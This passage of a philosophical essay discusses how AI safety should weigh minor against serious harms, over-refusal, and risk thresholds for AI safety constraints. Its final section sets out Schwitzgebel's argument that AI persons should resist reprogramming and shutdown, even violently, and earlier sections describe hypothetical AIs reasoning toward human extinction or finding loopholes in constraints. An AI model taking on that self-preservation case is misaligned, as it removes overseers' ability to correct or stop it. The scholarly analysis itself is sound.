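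Unlike the torturers' victims, none of the health chatbot's 200,000 users ends up with a severe harm. Their case is closer to Parfit's Single Torturer, who can press one button to give each of a thousand people a shock too weak to notice. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* discusses whether a negligible harm to each of many people could ever be as wrong as a substantial harm to one. It suggests that someone who would inflict tiny harms on enough people seems, in some cases, liable to be killed in defence of those people. If that is right, widespread minor harms can matter a great deal, though this is easier to believe about a torturer than about a company whose chatbot gives useless advice by mistake.

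T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known example on the other side. In the transmitter room of a television station, equipment has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can either interrupt the broadcast of a football match for 15 minutes to free him now, or leave him there for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching. In his theory, one has to be able to justify a principle to each person separately, so the viewers can't combine their individual complaints about missing 15 minutes of football into one that outweighs Jones's complaint about an hour of agony.

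By this reasoning, no amount of wasted time could justify letting the chatbot injure one more person. But it doesn't follow that wasted time doesn't matter. If Jones were not trapped, interrupting the match for no reason would be wrong, and it would be worse with a million viewers than with ten. Scanlon's example supports giving serious harms priority over minor ones, but not ignoring minor harms completely, as the definition does.

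The philosopher John Taurek went further and denied that numbers matter even for deaths. As D'Alessandro describes this view, one death is no smaller a harm than ten deaths or a million. People who refuse to add up harms to different people can still accept a limit on the number of serious injuries per million conversations, because the limit also protects each user individually. A chatbot with ten times the injury rate exposes the average user to ten times the risk.

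### Norcross and Voorhoeve

Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms of every size. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people are already committed to the view that enough headaches can be worse than a death. The argument has two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each face a 1 in a million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each face that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

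The first premise is plausible because the risks would lead to about five deaths. The second is plausible because people take similar risks for similar benefits. At the American rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, a drive of about 90 miles carries a 1 in a million risk of death, and many people would drive that far to avoid a day-long headache. If "better than" is transitive, the two premises imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

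One could reply that the driver takes a risk for her own benefit, whereas someone who dies so that others can avoid headaches gets nothing in return. This is a good reply if we know in advance who will die, as in the case *Comparing harms* (Norcross, 1997) discusses, where killing an innocent person would end a vast number of headaches. The reply is weaker for the health chatbot, because each user faces both a small risk of injury and a larger risk of wasting time, and nobody knows who will be unlucky.

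The chatbot's users could therefore compare the two risks. A 1 in 50 chance of losing ten minutes is an average loss of 12 seconds per conversation. The risk of serious injury is 1 in a million, so the two risks are equally bad if a serious injury is as bad as losing 12 million seconds, or about 139 days. Most people would surely consider death or a lasting injury much worse than that, so they should want the operator to work on the injuries first. Minor harms therefore don't automatically outweigh serious ones when they are added up.

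Norcross also has a more general argument for adding up harms. For any harm, there seems to be a slightly smaller one that would be worse if enough people suffered it. Enough lost legs would be worse than one death, enough lost feet worse than one lost leg, and so on down to headaches, so enough headaches would be worse than one death. Critics respond that "worse than" may not be transitive over such a series, or that the series must break somewhere, at a harm that no number of slightly smaller ones could outweigh. But denying transitivity makes it hard to rank options, and nobody has found an obvious place for the break.

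Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is "relevant" to it, roughly if someone facing the smaller harm could permissibly avoid it instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. You may save your own leg rather than a stranger's life, but you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. So enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. D'Alessandro describes a similar view, using permanent paraplegia instead of a lost leg.

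Voorhoeve's view seems closest to what most people believe, and it resembles the definition based on serious harm, which adds up serious harms and ignores minor ones. But the definition has one fixed line between the harms that count and those that don't, whereas Voorhoeve's line depends on the harm on the other side of the comparison. Ten lost minutes are irrelevant to a death but might be relevant to a lost hour. Suppose one chatbot gives 100,000 people a week of vomiting and another leaves one person with a permanently stiff finger. If only lasting injuries are serious, the definition counts the finger and ignores the vomiting. By Voorhoeve's test, a week of vomiting is probably relevant to a stiff finger, so 100,000 cases would easily outweigh it.

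Norcross's series of harms, each slightly smaller than the last, is a problem for Voorhoeve's view because each harm is relevant to the next. The view also leaves the boundary of relevance vague. A developer deciding what to fix first could still use the view without settling these problems. The developer would put serious injuries ahead of any number of lost minutes, then choose between improvements that don't affect anyone's health by the number of lost minutes.

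### Three ways to treat minor harms

The simplest policy is to leave minor harms out of safety and call them quality defects, like a slow website. The best argument for this is that it reserves "unsafe" for grave danger. Fearnley and Habli caution that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept too broad to be useful in practice. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix minor harms, because users usually notice when a chatbot wastes their time, and many can switch to a competitor.

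But users may like a minor harm. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, rather than that it gave more useful advice. A company that treated sycophancy purely as a matter of quality might conclude from customer ratings that its chatbot should be more sycophantic.

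Another policy is to add every harm, minor or serious, into one expected total. This avoids a sharp line between harms that count fully and harms that don't count at all, so the 100,000 people who spent a week vomiting would get their due. It also fits much of what societies already do. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006), a post on an economics blog, argues that we accept some horrible deaths for the sake of small benefits to many people, for example when coal miners risk their lives so that others can have electricity. (Electricity also keeps hospitals running, so the benefits of coal mining aren't all small.)

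The main objection is that a total allows saved time to offset injuries, and this becomes more of a problem as a system gets safer. Suppose a serious injury is as bad as losing five years. The chatbot's 10 injuries a day then amount to 50 years, far more than the 3.8 years of wasted time. If the operator reduces injuries to one every ten days, they amount to half a year per day, and wasted time makes up most of the total. A change that halved wasted time would save 1.9 years a day, so it would lower the total even if it raised injuries to nearly one every two days.

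Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* gives a reason to resist this. It argues that law and ordinary moral reasoning give avoiding harm priority over providing benefits, and that this priority comes from the value of autonomy. Serious physical harm interferes with much of what people want to do with their lives. Losing ten minutes hardly interferes with any of it, even when it happens to 200,000 people. Someone who adds up harms could give injuries much more weight, but the same problem would return once injuries became rare enough.

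The remaining policy is to give minor harms a separate, laxer limit, as aviation regulators do for passengers' discomfort. An operator might promise that no more than 1 conversation in 40 will waste a user's time, and that even heavy users will lose less than ten hours a year. The yearly limit would also cover harms that build up in one person. The health chatbot would meet both limits. Minor harms would then count, but no amount of saved time could make up for exceeding the limit on serious injuries.

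The numbers would be arbitrary, as D'Alessandro says of probability thresholds generally. A bigger objection is that if exceeding the limit made a system "unsafe", a merely irritating chatbot would get the same label as one that killed people. Developers would also have a strong incentive to avoid minor harms by refusing to answer. This incentive would be strongest if every minor harm made a system unsafe, because then only a chatbot that answered almost nothing could pass.

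In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which tests for mistaken refusals with 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running computer program. Meta's Llama 2 model, with its original instructions, refused more than a third of them outright. Llama 2 is now old, and the researchers wrote the questions to provoke refusals, so the result doesn't show how often current models refuse ordinary questions. Anthropic now reports how often its models refuse harmless requests as well as how often they comply with harmful ones.

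Refusals can easily do more harm than they prevent. Suppose the health chatbot stops giving useless advice, but only by also refusing 1 in 20 of the questions it would have answered well. If each of the 500,000 users affected each day spends ten minutes finding the answer elsewhere, they lose 9.5 years in total, compared with the 3.8 years that the refusals save. If 1 in 100,000 of them gives up looking and suffers a serious injury that a good answer would have prevented, there are 5 more serious injuries a day. All of these losses count as harms under a default of competent advice, but none do under a default of no advice, which would let the operator report a large improvement.

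A separate limit on minor harms can work if needless refusals count towards it and exceeding it doesn't make a system unsafe. The operator of an irritating chatbot would have to admit that it wastes too much of people's time, but could still truthfully call it safe. Some people would call this a numerical quality standard, but that disagreement would be mostly about the name.

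## Safety as a limit on what a system may choose

Defining safety as the reliable absence of serious harm lets people judge a system from outside, by its rate of serious harm. A developer could also turn the definition into a rule that the system itself follows, such as never choosing an action that is too likely to cause serious harm. A system can be safe without such a rule, as a spelling checker is. The health chatbot could follow the rule perfectly and still injure people, because it does not predict any danger when it misstates a dose. The rule works only on harms that a system can predict. It therefore matters most for capable agents, which might predict that an action will cause serious harm and still choose it as the best option.

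One might hope that an AI with good moral principles wouldn't need the rule.

### Moral AI and safe AI

D'Alessandro argues against this hope, because he thinks an AI can be moral without being safe and safe without being moral. On his account, an AI is morally aligned only if it has a set of rules or heuristics, *M*, that meets three conditions:

1. **Applicability.** *M* can evaluate almost any action in any context, and the AI can approximate the answer accurately and quickly enough to use it.
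2. **Guidance.** *M* largely determines what the AI does. An AI that gave moral permissibility a weight of 0.2 and efficient use of resources a weight of 0.8 would fail.
3. **Morality.** *M* has a good claim to be called moral, for example because it comes from a plausible moral theory. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could meet the other two conditions but not this one.

His abusive chatbot in a sandbox is safe but not moral. He also imagines the opposite case, an AI that judges actions only by their consequences and finds that it could do the most good by sacrificing many human test subjects. It may follow its moral theory perfectly, but it is clearly unsafe.

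A sceptic could object that justified harm can't be unsafe. On this view, a morally aligned AI's acts are justified, so any harm they do is appropriate, and it would be a mistake to criticise that harm as unsafe.

D'Alessandro replies that a morally aligned AI might follow a popular but false moral theory, in which case its acts may not be justified. He adds that even a morally required act may not be the best thing to do all things considered. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Andrea can attend a distant college that is central to her plans or stay near her struggling family, who need her support. Morality favours staying, but Dorsey thinks it would be appropriate for her to go.

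His most important reply is that people will rarely know that an AI is following the correct morality. They would have to be confident that the rules are right, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it can't apply them directly. Someone who is 90% sure of each claim, and thinks the four are independent, should be only about 66% sure of all of them.

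The sceptic also seems wrong to treat "unsafe" as a moral criticism. An ambulance driver who speeds through a red light may be doing the right thing but still endangers pedestrians, and people can describe that danger without blaming the driver.

### Four reasons to put safety first

D'Alessandro gives four reasons for thinking that safety should take priority over morality when the two conflict and the risk of catastrophe is large enough. He doesn't think safety should always take priority.

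The strongest argument for this limit is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. This should persuade even someone who thinks morality always comes first, since she might be wrong about whether the AI has the right principles. Safety measures can also cause irreversible harm. If a restriction delays a vaccine by a year, nobody can bring back the people who die because of the delay, but the survivors can still lift the restriction.

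Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, also argues that banning an AI from mass killing should improve its behaviour even if mass killing could, in principle, be justified, because an AI that favours it is much more likely to be misaligned than right. To use invented numbers, suppose developers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that their AI is misaligned in a way that would make it favour killing millions of people, and a 1 in a million chance that they would really want it to do so. If they then learn that the AI favours the killing, they should consider misalignment about 10,000 times more likely than a correct moral insight.

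D'Alessandro's other reasons are weaker. He suggests that people could have good non-moral reasons to resist a morally right extinction, such as the loss of their long-term projects. This won't persuade anyone who thinks moral reasons override all others. He also points out that there may be no moral truths for an AI to follow, whereas people certainly have reasons of self-interest to protect their future. But some arguments against objective moral reasons also count against objective reasons of self-interest, so this contrast is less certain than he suggests.

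The remaining reason comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thought it would be right for humans to resist, out of something like loyalty to humanity. Many people will share that reaction. But people have used loyalty to a nation or race to excuse terrible acts, so a defender of this view has to explain why loyalty to a species is different.

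The case for safety depends mostly on the possibility of irreversible harm and moral error. Irreversibility matters much less for an injury that usually heals, such as a bystander's broken rib.

### How rules against harm could permit a catastrophe

Deontology is the family of moral theories based on duties rather than consequences. D'Alessandro argues that several standard versions could lead a powerful AI to threaten humanity, even though deontology usually includes strong duties not to harm people and so seems like a natural choice for a safe AI.

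On moderate versions, the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. It is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but perhaps not to save a million. A child will experience both pains and pleasures. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the pleasures of a typical life aren't dramatically greater than its pains, then having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar reached the same conclusion from the bleaker premise that most lives are very bad, but this argument requires only that they aren't overwhelmingly good.

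An AI that accepted the argument might simply refuse to help anyone have children. But suppose it expected people to use it to colonise other galaxies, and so to help create 10^23 new people. If its goal was to commit as few wrongs as possible over time, it might conclude that killing the 10^10 people alive now was the lesser wrong. If it could not commit a serious wrong even to avoid committing more later, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and a superhumanly persuasive AI might succeed.

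Contractualist theories, which base morality on principles that people could reasonably accept, have a similar problem. Many of them forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent, and nobody consents to being born. Theories on which numbers don't matter can be even less safe. One proposal is to choose between saving a smaller and a larger group by flipping a coin weighted by their sizes. D'Alessandro calculates that in a choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population, this method gives only two to one odds against extinction.

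These arguments have many disputable steps, and most deontologists who found that their theory recommended extinction would conclude that something was wrong with the theory. D'Alessandro agrees, but thinks we can't rely on an AI to have the same common sense. This worry seems strongest for an AI that reasons from a fixed theory. An AI trained to imitate ordinary moral judgements can also meet his conditions for moral alignment, and it would presumably reject extinction as most people do. His arguments show that good moral principles don't guarantee safety, but not that they usually lead to disaster.

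### Adding safety constraints

The obvious solution is to give the AI a set of safety constraints, *S*, as well as its moral rules, *M*. *S* might include "never kill people". The AI would choose the option *M* ranks highest among those *S* allows. It seems to be both moral and safe by design.

An AI can rarely predict with certainty whether an action will kill someone, so *S* has to specify how likely a death must be before the constraint applies.

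If *S* forbids every action with any chance of killing someone, it forbids virtually everything and leaves the AI with no safe options. At the other extreme, *S* could forbid only actions that are certain to kill. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that almost nothing is certain, so this constraint would hardly ever apply. It would let an AI take serious risks with its users' lives.

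The remaining option is a threshold *t* somewhere in between, which researchers often suggest for rule-based ethical systems, according to *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). Any threshold is arbitrary, but that doesn't seem a decisive objection. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too, and roads are safer with them.

D'Alessandro's more serious objection is that a threshold gives an AI no way to choose when every option's risk exceeds it. Suppose *t* is 5% and an AI controls a damaged dam. If it releases water, there is a 7% chance that one worker will drown. If it holds the water back, there is a 6% chance that the dam will collapse and kill 10,000 people. *S* forbids both options because both risks exceed *t*.

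The AI could choose the option with the lower probability of killing anyone, but it would then hold the water back and risk 10,000 lives to protect one. It could instead ignore *S* and follow *M*, but then the safety constraints would stop working in emergencies, when people need them most. It seems better to minimise expected deaths, which are 0.07 if the AI releases the water and 600 if it doesn't. But a threshold alone doesn't include that rule, so *S* needs a way to rank forbidden actions by severity as well as probability.

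### Two permitted risks

Thresholds also work poorly for combinations of actions. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person but permissible to kill a deliberate attacker, and nobody is sure whether the skier is doing it on purpose.

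Suppose we may shoot him only if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. Now imagine two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different group of ten people. Each has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule allows us to shoot either one, but if we shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.96^2 = 0.0784

or 7.84%, which is above the limit. So each shot is permissible, but the pair is not.

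Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one alone defuses it but cutting both sets it off. The skiers' case is different because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

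In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith by appealing to the individualism of deontology. On this approach, one has to justify the risk to each skier separately, and neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being killed while innocent, so no one can complain about the 7.84% risk, which no individual faces.

Huemer gives a counterexample to limits of this kind. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier fighting a just war can end it in two ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer randomly choose one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk, so the limit permits the missile and forbids the shot, even though the missile is certain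 to kill a million innocent people.

One could avoid this by also limiting the total harm, much as Britain's workplace safety regulator has one criterion for the risk to each person and another for disasters. But a limit on the total again raises the problem of two actions that each cause just less harm than it allows.

Another reply is to apply the limit to a whole series of actions, so that earlier risks count toward it. After we shoot one skier, we have used up most of our permitted risk and may not shoot the other. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose courts convict people only when the chance that they are innocent is at most 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the 5% limit. Even under this extremely cautious standard, if every conviction carried the maximum risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would pass 5% after about 1,000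 convictions.

It is also unclear whose earlier actions should count. If every jury's decisions count, the standard of proof rises with each trial in the country. If only a juror's own decisions count, a juror who has already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of being innocent would need about 99% certainty to convict in the next trial, while a new juror would need only 95%.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions and assign harms finite weights. If killing someone for certain has a large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of killing someone has weight *p* × *W*. Suppose a killing is as bad as a million headaches. A 4% risk of killing someone is then as bad as 40,000 headaches, so an action that carries this risk and cures 50,000 headaches is justified. The risks of two such actions are together as bad as 80,000 headaches, and the actions cure 100,000, so the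 pair is justified too.

This removes the paradox, but curing slightly more than a million headaches would now justify an act that is certain to kill someone. Huemer could reply that *W* should be much larger. But developers want a constraint partly because an AI may misjudge the benefits of its actions, and a constraint with a finite weight fails if the AI overestimates those benefits by enough.

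Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argued in 2019 that people who accept absolute priorities can still use ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. One way is to cap the total value of lesser benefits. If a death counts as −1 and cured headaches can never be worth more than 0.05 in total, then curing enough headaches can justify a 4% risk of death but never a 6% risk. An AI that uses this method can also rank options that are all harmful, because each has an expected value.

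Two actions with 4% risks together cause 0.08 expected deaths, which is more than any number of cured headaches could justify. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because whether the second action is right depends on whether one does the first. If the first has already cured enough headaches to approach the ceiling, curing more adds very little value. This is also a drawback, because the billionth person's headache hurts just as much as the first person's.

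### Barrington's five requirements

D'Alessandro quotes five requirements that Barrington sets for an adequate theory of duties under risk:

- It forbids actions that are sufficiently likely to violate a duty, whatever their consequences.
- It allows good consequences to justify sufficiently small risks.
- It tells agents to minimise the severity of violations.
- It remains sensitive to small probabilities.
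- It puts higher-ranking duties ahead of lower-ranking considerations.

A bare threshold can satisfy the first two but ignores severity, and it treats every probability below *t* as if it were zero.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington tries to do better by rounding. The AI calculates the expected violation of its duties, such as the expected number of people it will kill, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number. It picks the option with the lowest rounded total and uses ordinary expected value to break ties.

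Suppose the AI rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.1. A 4% chance of killing one person is 0.04 expected deaths, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify the risk. A 4% chance of killing 1,000 people is 40 expected deaths, which doesn't round to zero. At the damaged dam, the expected deaths are 0.1 if the AI releases the water and 600 if it doesn't, so it releases the water.

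Rounding handles severity and forced choices much better than a threshold does, but two 4% risks that each round to zero still add up to 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. Barrington recognises the problem and suggests rounding more finely once an agent has already taken some risk. This amounts to counting earlier risks, so it seems open to Huemer's objection about courts.

Another of Barrington's examples shows that, oddly, the theory can require an act under uncertainty that it would not support if the facts were known, whatever they were. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in position, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and not pulling it does nothing. If a 1% risk of killing her is small enough to round to zero,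 Ronnie should pull the trigger, because it might save many people. But if he knew the loaded chamber was in position, his duty not to kill would forbid it, and if he knew an empty chamber was in position, he would have no reason to frighten her.

So Ronnie should pull the trigger only while he doesn't know which chamber is in position. Barrington considers this a reasonable result of having duties as well as caring about consequences. But this rule would give Ronnie a reason not to look, since he would never pull the trigger if he looked. A developer should worry about a rule that could similarly discourage an AI from finding out whether an action is dangerous.

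Barrington suggests two ways to train an AI with such constraints. A developer could penalise risky actions even when they turn out well. For example, an AI that prescribed a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient would get a penalty even if the patient survived and felt better. The developer could instead train one module to propose actions and another to veto those with unacceptable risks. Either way, the AI would have an incentive to find loopholes. An AI forbidden to kill people might make their lives so miserable that they killed themselves, so the wording of the constraint matters as much as the method for handling risk.

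### One permitted risk, millions of times

A deployed AI system takes similar risks far more often than any juror. The health chatbot has a 1 in a million risk of seriously injuring someone in each conversation, and it holds 10 million conversations a day. A limit of 5% per conversation would let it continue indefinitely, injuring about 10 people a day. If the limit applied to all its conversations together, the chance of at least one serious injury would pass 5% after about 51,000 conversations, which takes about seven minutes.

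Huemer's question about whose risks to count is especially hard for AI because thousands of copies of the chatbot may be running at once. If each copy is a separate agent, each has its own risk allowance, and the operator can increase the total allowed risk by starting more copies. If all the copies are one agent, they share a single allowance and have to stop after seven minutes.

The definition based on serious harm largely avoids this problem because it limits the rate of harm, which doesn't rise with the number of conversations as the probability of at least one injury does. The definition can allow any number of conversations, but only because it doesn't prohibit serious harm absolutely. An operator that meets the limit still knows that it will eventually injure someone, just as a fair court system will eventually convict an innocent person.

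The operator is also better placed than the chatbot to control the total number of injuries. It knows how many conversations take place each day, so it can decide how many injuries would be tolerable and calculate the average rate this requires. For example, to average no more than one serious injury a day, it would need a rate of at most 1 in 10 million conversations.

But it shouldn't simply tell the chatbot to refuse any conversation above that rate. A user with chest pain may have a much higher chance of serious injury whatever the chatbot says, and refusing to answer could be the most dangerous response. For such a user, the chatbot needs a ranking of harmful options as well as a limit.

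### The person on the bridge

Even a good ranking might conflict with morality. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Someone has fallen into the water below and will drown without help, and another person is blocking the bridge. The robot can wait for the second person to move, or rush to the rescue and risk pushing them into the water.

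Dargasz thinks that morality may well require the rescue, but that taking such a risk would arguably be unsafe. So safety constraints alone can't make an agent moral. The thesis proposes an agent that learns from case-by-case feedback which moral reasons take priority. Its trainers could teach it to put rescues above some safety constraints, or to put the constraints first.

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, would probably say that the robot is still safe. Baum defines safety as robustness against harmful malfunctions in foreseeable and intended uses. In a similar example, a household robot sees that a bus is about to hit a child and pushes a bystander aside to save the child, despite the risk of breaking the bystander's rib. If the designers intended the robot to make such rescues, the push isn't a malfunction. Baum concludes that in practice, an ethical AI will also be safe.

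This resolves the conflict, but it allows a system that causes serious harm to count as safe. Baum also imagines CritIs, an AI that terrorists use to attack critical infrastructure. CritIs never malfunctions, so on Baum's definition it may be perfectly safe, though unethical. Baum accepts this to keep safety separate from morality. But the people whose hospitals lost power would hardly call CritIs safe, and engineers don't call Leveson's chemical plant safe just because it works as intended.

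The definition based on serious harm counts CritIs as unsafe, but it can count a robot that attempts the rescue as safe. Suppose the delivery robot faces this dilemma once in 10 million crossings, and half of its rescues kill the person on the bridge. That adds one death per 20 million crossings. If the limit were one death per million crossings, the robot could be safe even though it sometimes chooses a very dangerous action. Each death still counts toward the limit, but calling it a serious harm doesn't imply that the robot acted wrongly.

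However, the definition doesn't avoid the conflict when it is used as a rule for the robot's own choices. Suppose rushing across has a 30% chance of killing the person on the bridge, while waiting has a 90% chance of letting the other person drown. A rule with a 5% limit on the deaths the robot causes would make it wait. If letting someone drown also counts as causing harm, both options exceed the limit. A rule that minimises expected deaths would favour rushing across.

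Whether a robot does harm by letting someone drown depends on what people normally expect of it. They don't expect delivery robots to rescue anyone, so a delivery robot that does nothing arguably harms nobody, whereas a lifeguard robot that does nothing causes harm. A developer who wants the delivery robot to attempt the rescue therefore has to allow an exception to the rule limiting its choices, and accept the risk that the robot will sometimes use the exception wrongly.

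### AI systems with human-like moral standing

By AI persons, Schwitzgebel means systems with moral standing similar to a human's, perhaps because they are conscious and can suffer. His argument against designing them to be safe has two premises:

1. Safe and aligned AI systems can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI system with human-like moral standing should be able to do both.

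It follows that no such system should be both safe and aligned, where "aligned" means having goals that match human goals. A developer could reply that an AI might be able to rebel but never want to. Schwitzgebel therefore offers another version of the argument, in which AI persons should actually be inclined to rebel against oppression, and safe and aligned ones would lack that inclination.

The second premise is based on the importance of self-respect. A soldier who dies to save a child may be admirable, but Schwitzgebel thinks it would be a mistake to die to save the child's left hand, or to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death. In his view, a fully safe and aligned AI would have to make such sacrifices. He concedes that his argument won't persuade classical utilitarians, who may approve of a world full of delighted AI servants.

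The definition based on serious harm avoids much of this objection because it demands far less of an AI person than Schwitzgebel's definition does. An AI person could quit its job, or refuse to give up its motorcycle to a human who wanted it, without seriously harming anyone. It could probably also decline the soldier's sacrifices. If nobody has good reason to expect it to die to save a child's hand, its refusal doesn't harm the child by that default.

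The conflict remains over violence. Schwitzgebel thinks AI persons should be inclined to resist reprogramming and shutdown, by harmful means if warranted, and to revolt violently if people treat them badly enough. AI persons with this inclination could still have a low rate of serious harm if people treated them well. Suppose 1 owner in 10,000 badly abuses an AI person, and 1 in 100 of those owners is seriously injured when it fights back. Then 1 owner in a million is seriously injured this way.

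The company could reduce this rate by refusing to sell to abusive owners or by removing the AI's inclination to defend itself. Under the definition, these are equally good ways to improve safety, but Schwitzgebel would consider the second a grave wrong. So the definition provides no reason to avoid creating servile AI persons, though it doesn't require them.

A strict rule against seriously harming humans would be more objectionable. An AI person that followed it would have to let an attacker destroy it rather than break his arm. The rule could allow self-defence, but the AI would then have to judge for itself when humans were oppressing it. Developers who fear that a powerful AI might rationalise harming people would be reluctant to trust that judgement.

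Schwitzgebel prefers to avoid the choice. He argues that people who want safe and aligned AI can build systems without human-like moral standing, and that they should not design a system to be safe and aligned unless they know it lacks that standing. He would allow an exception if creating one safe superintelligent person were the only way to save humanity.
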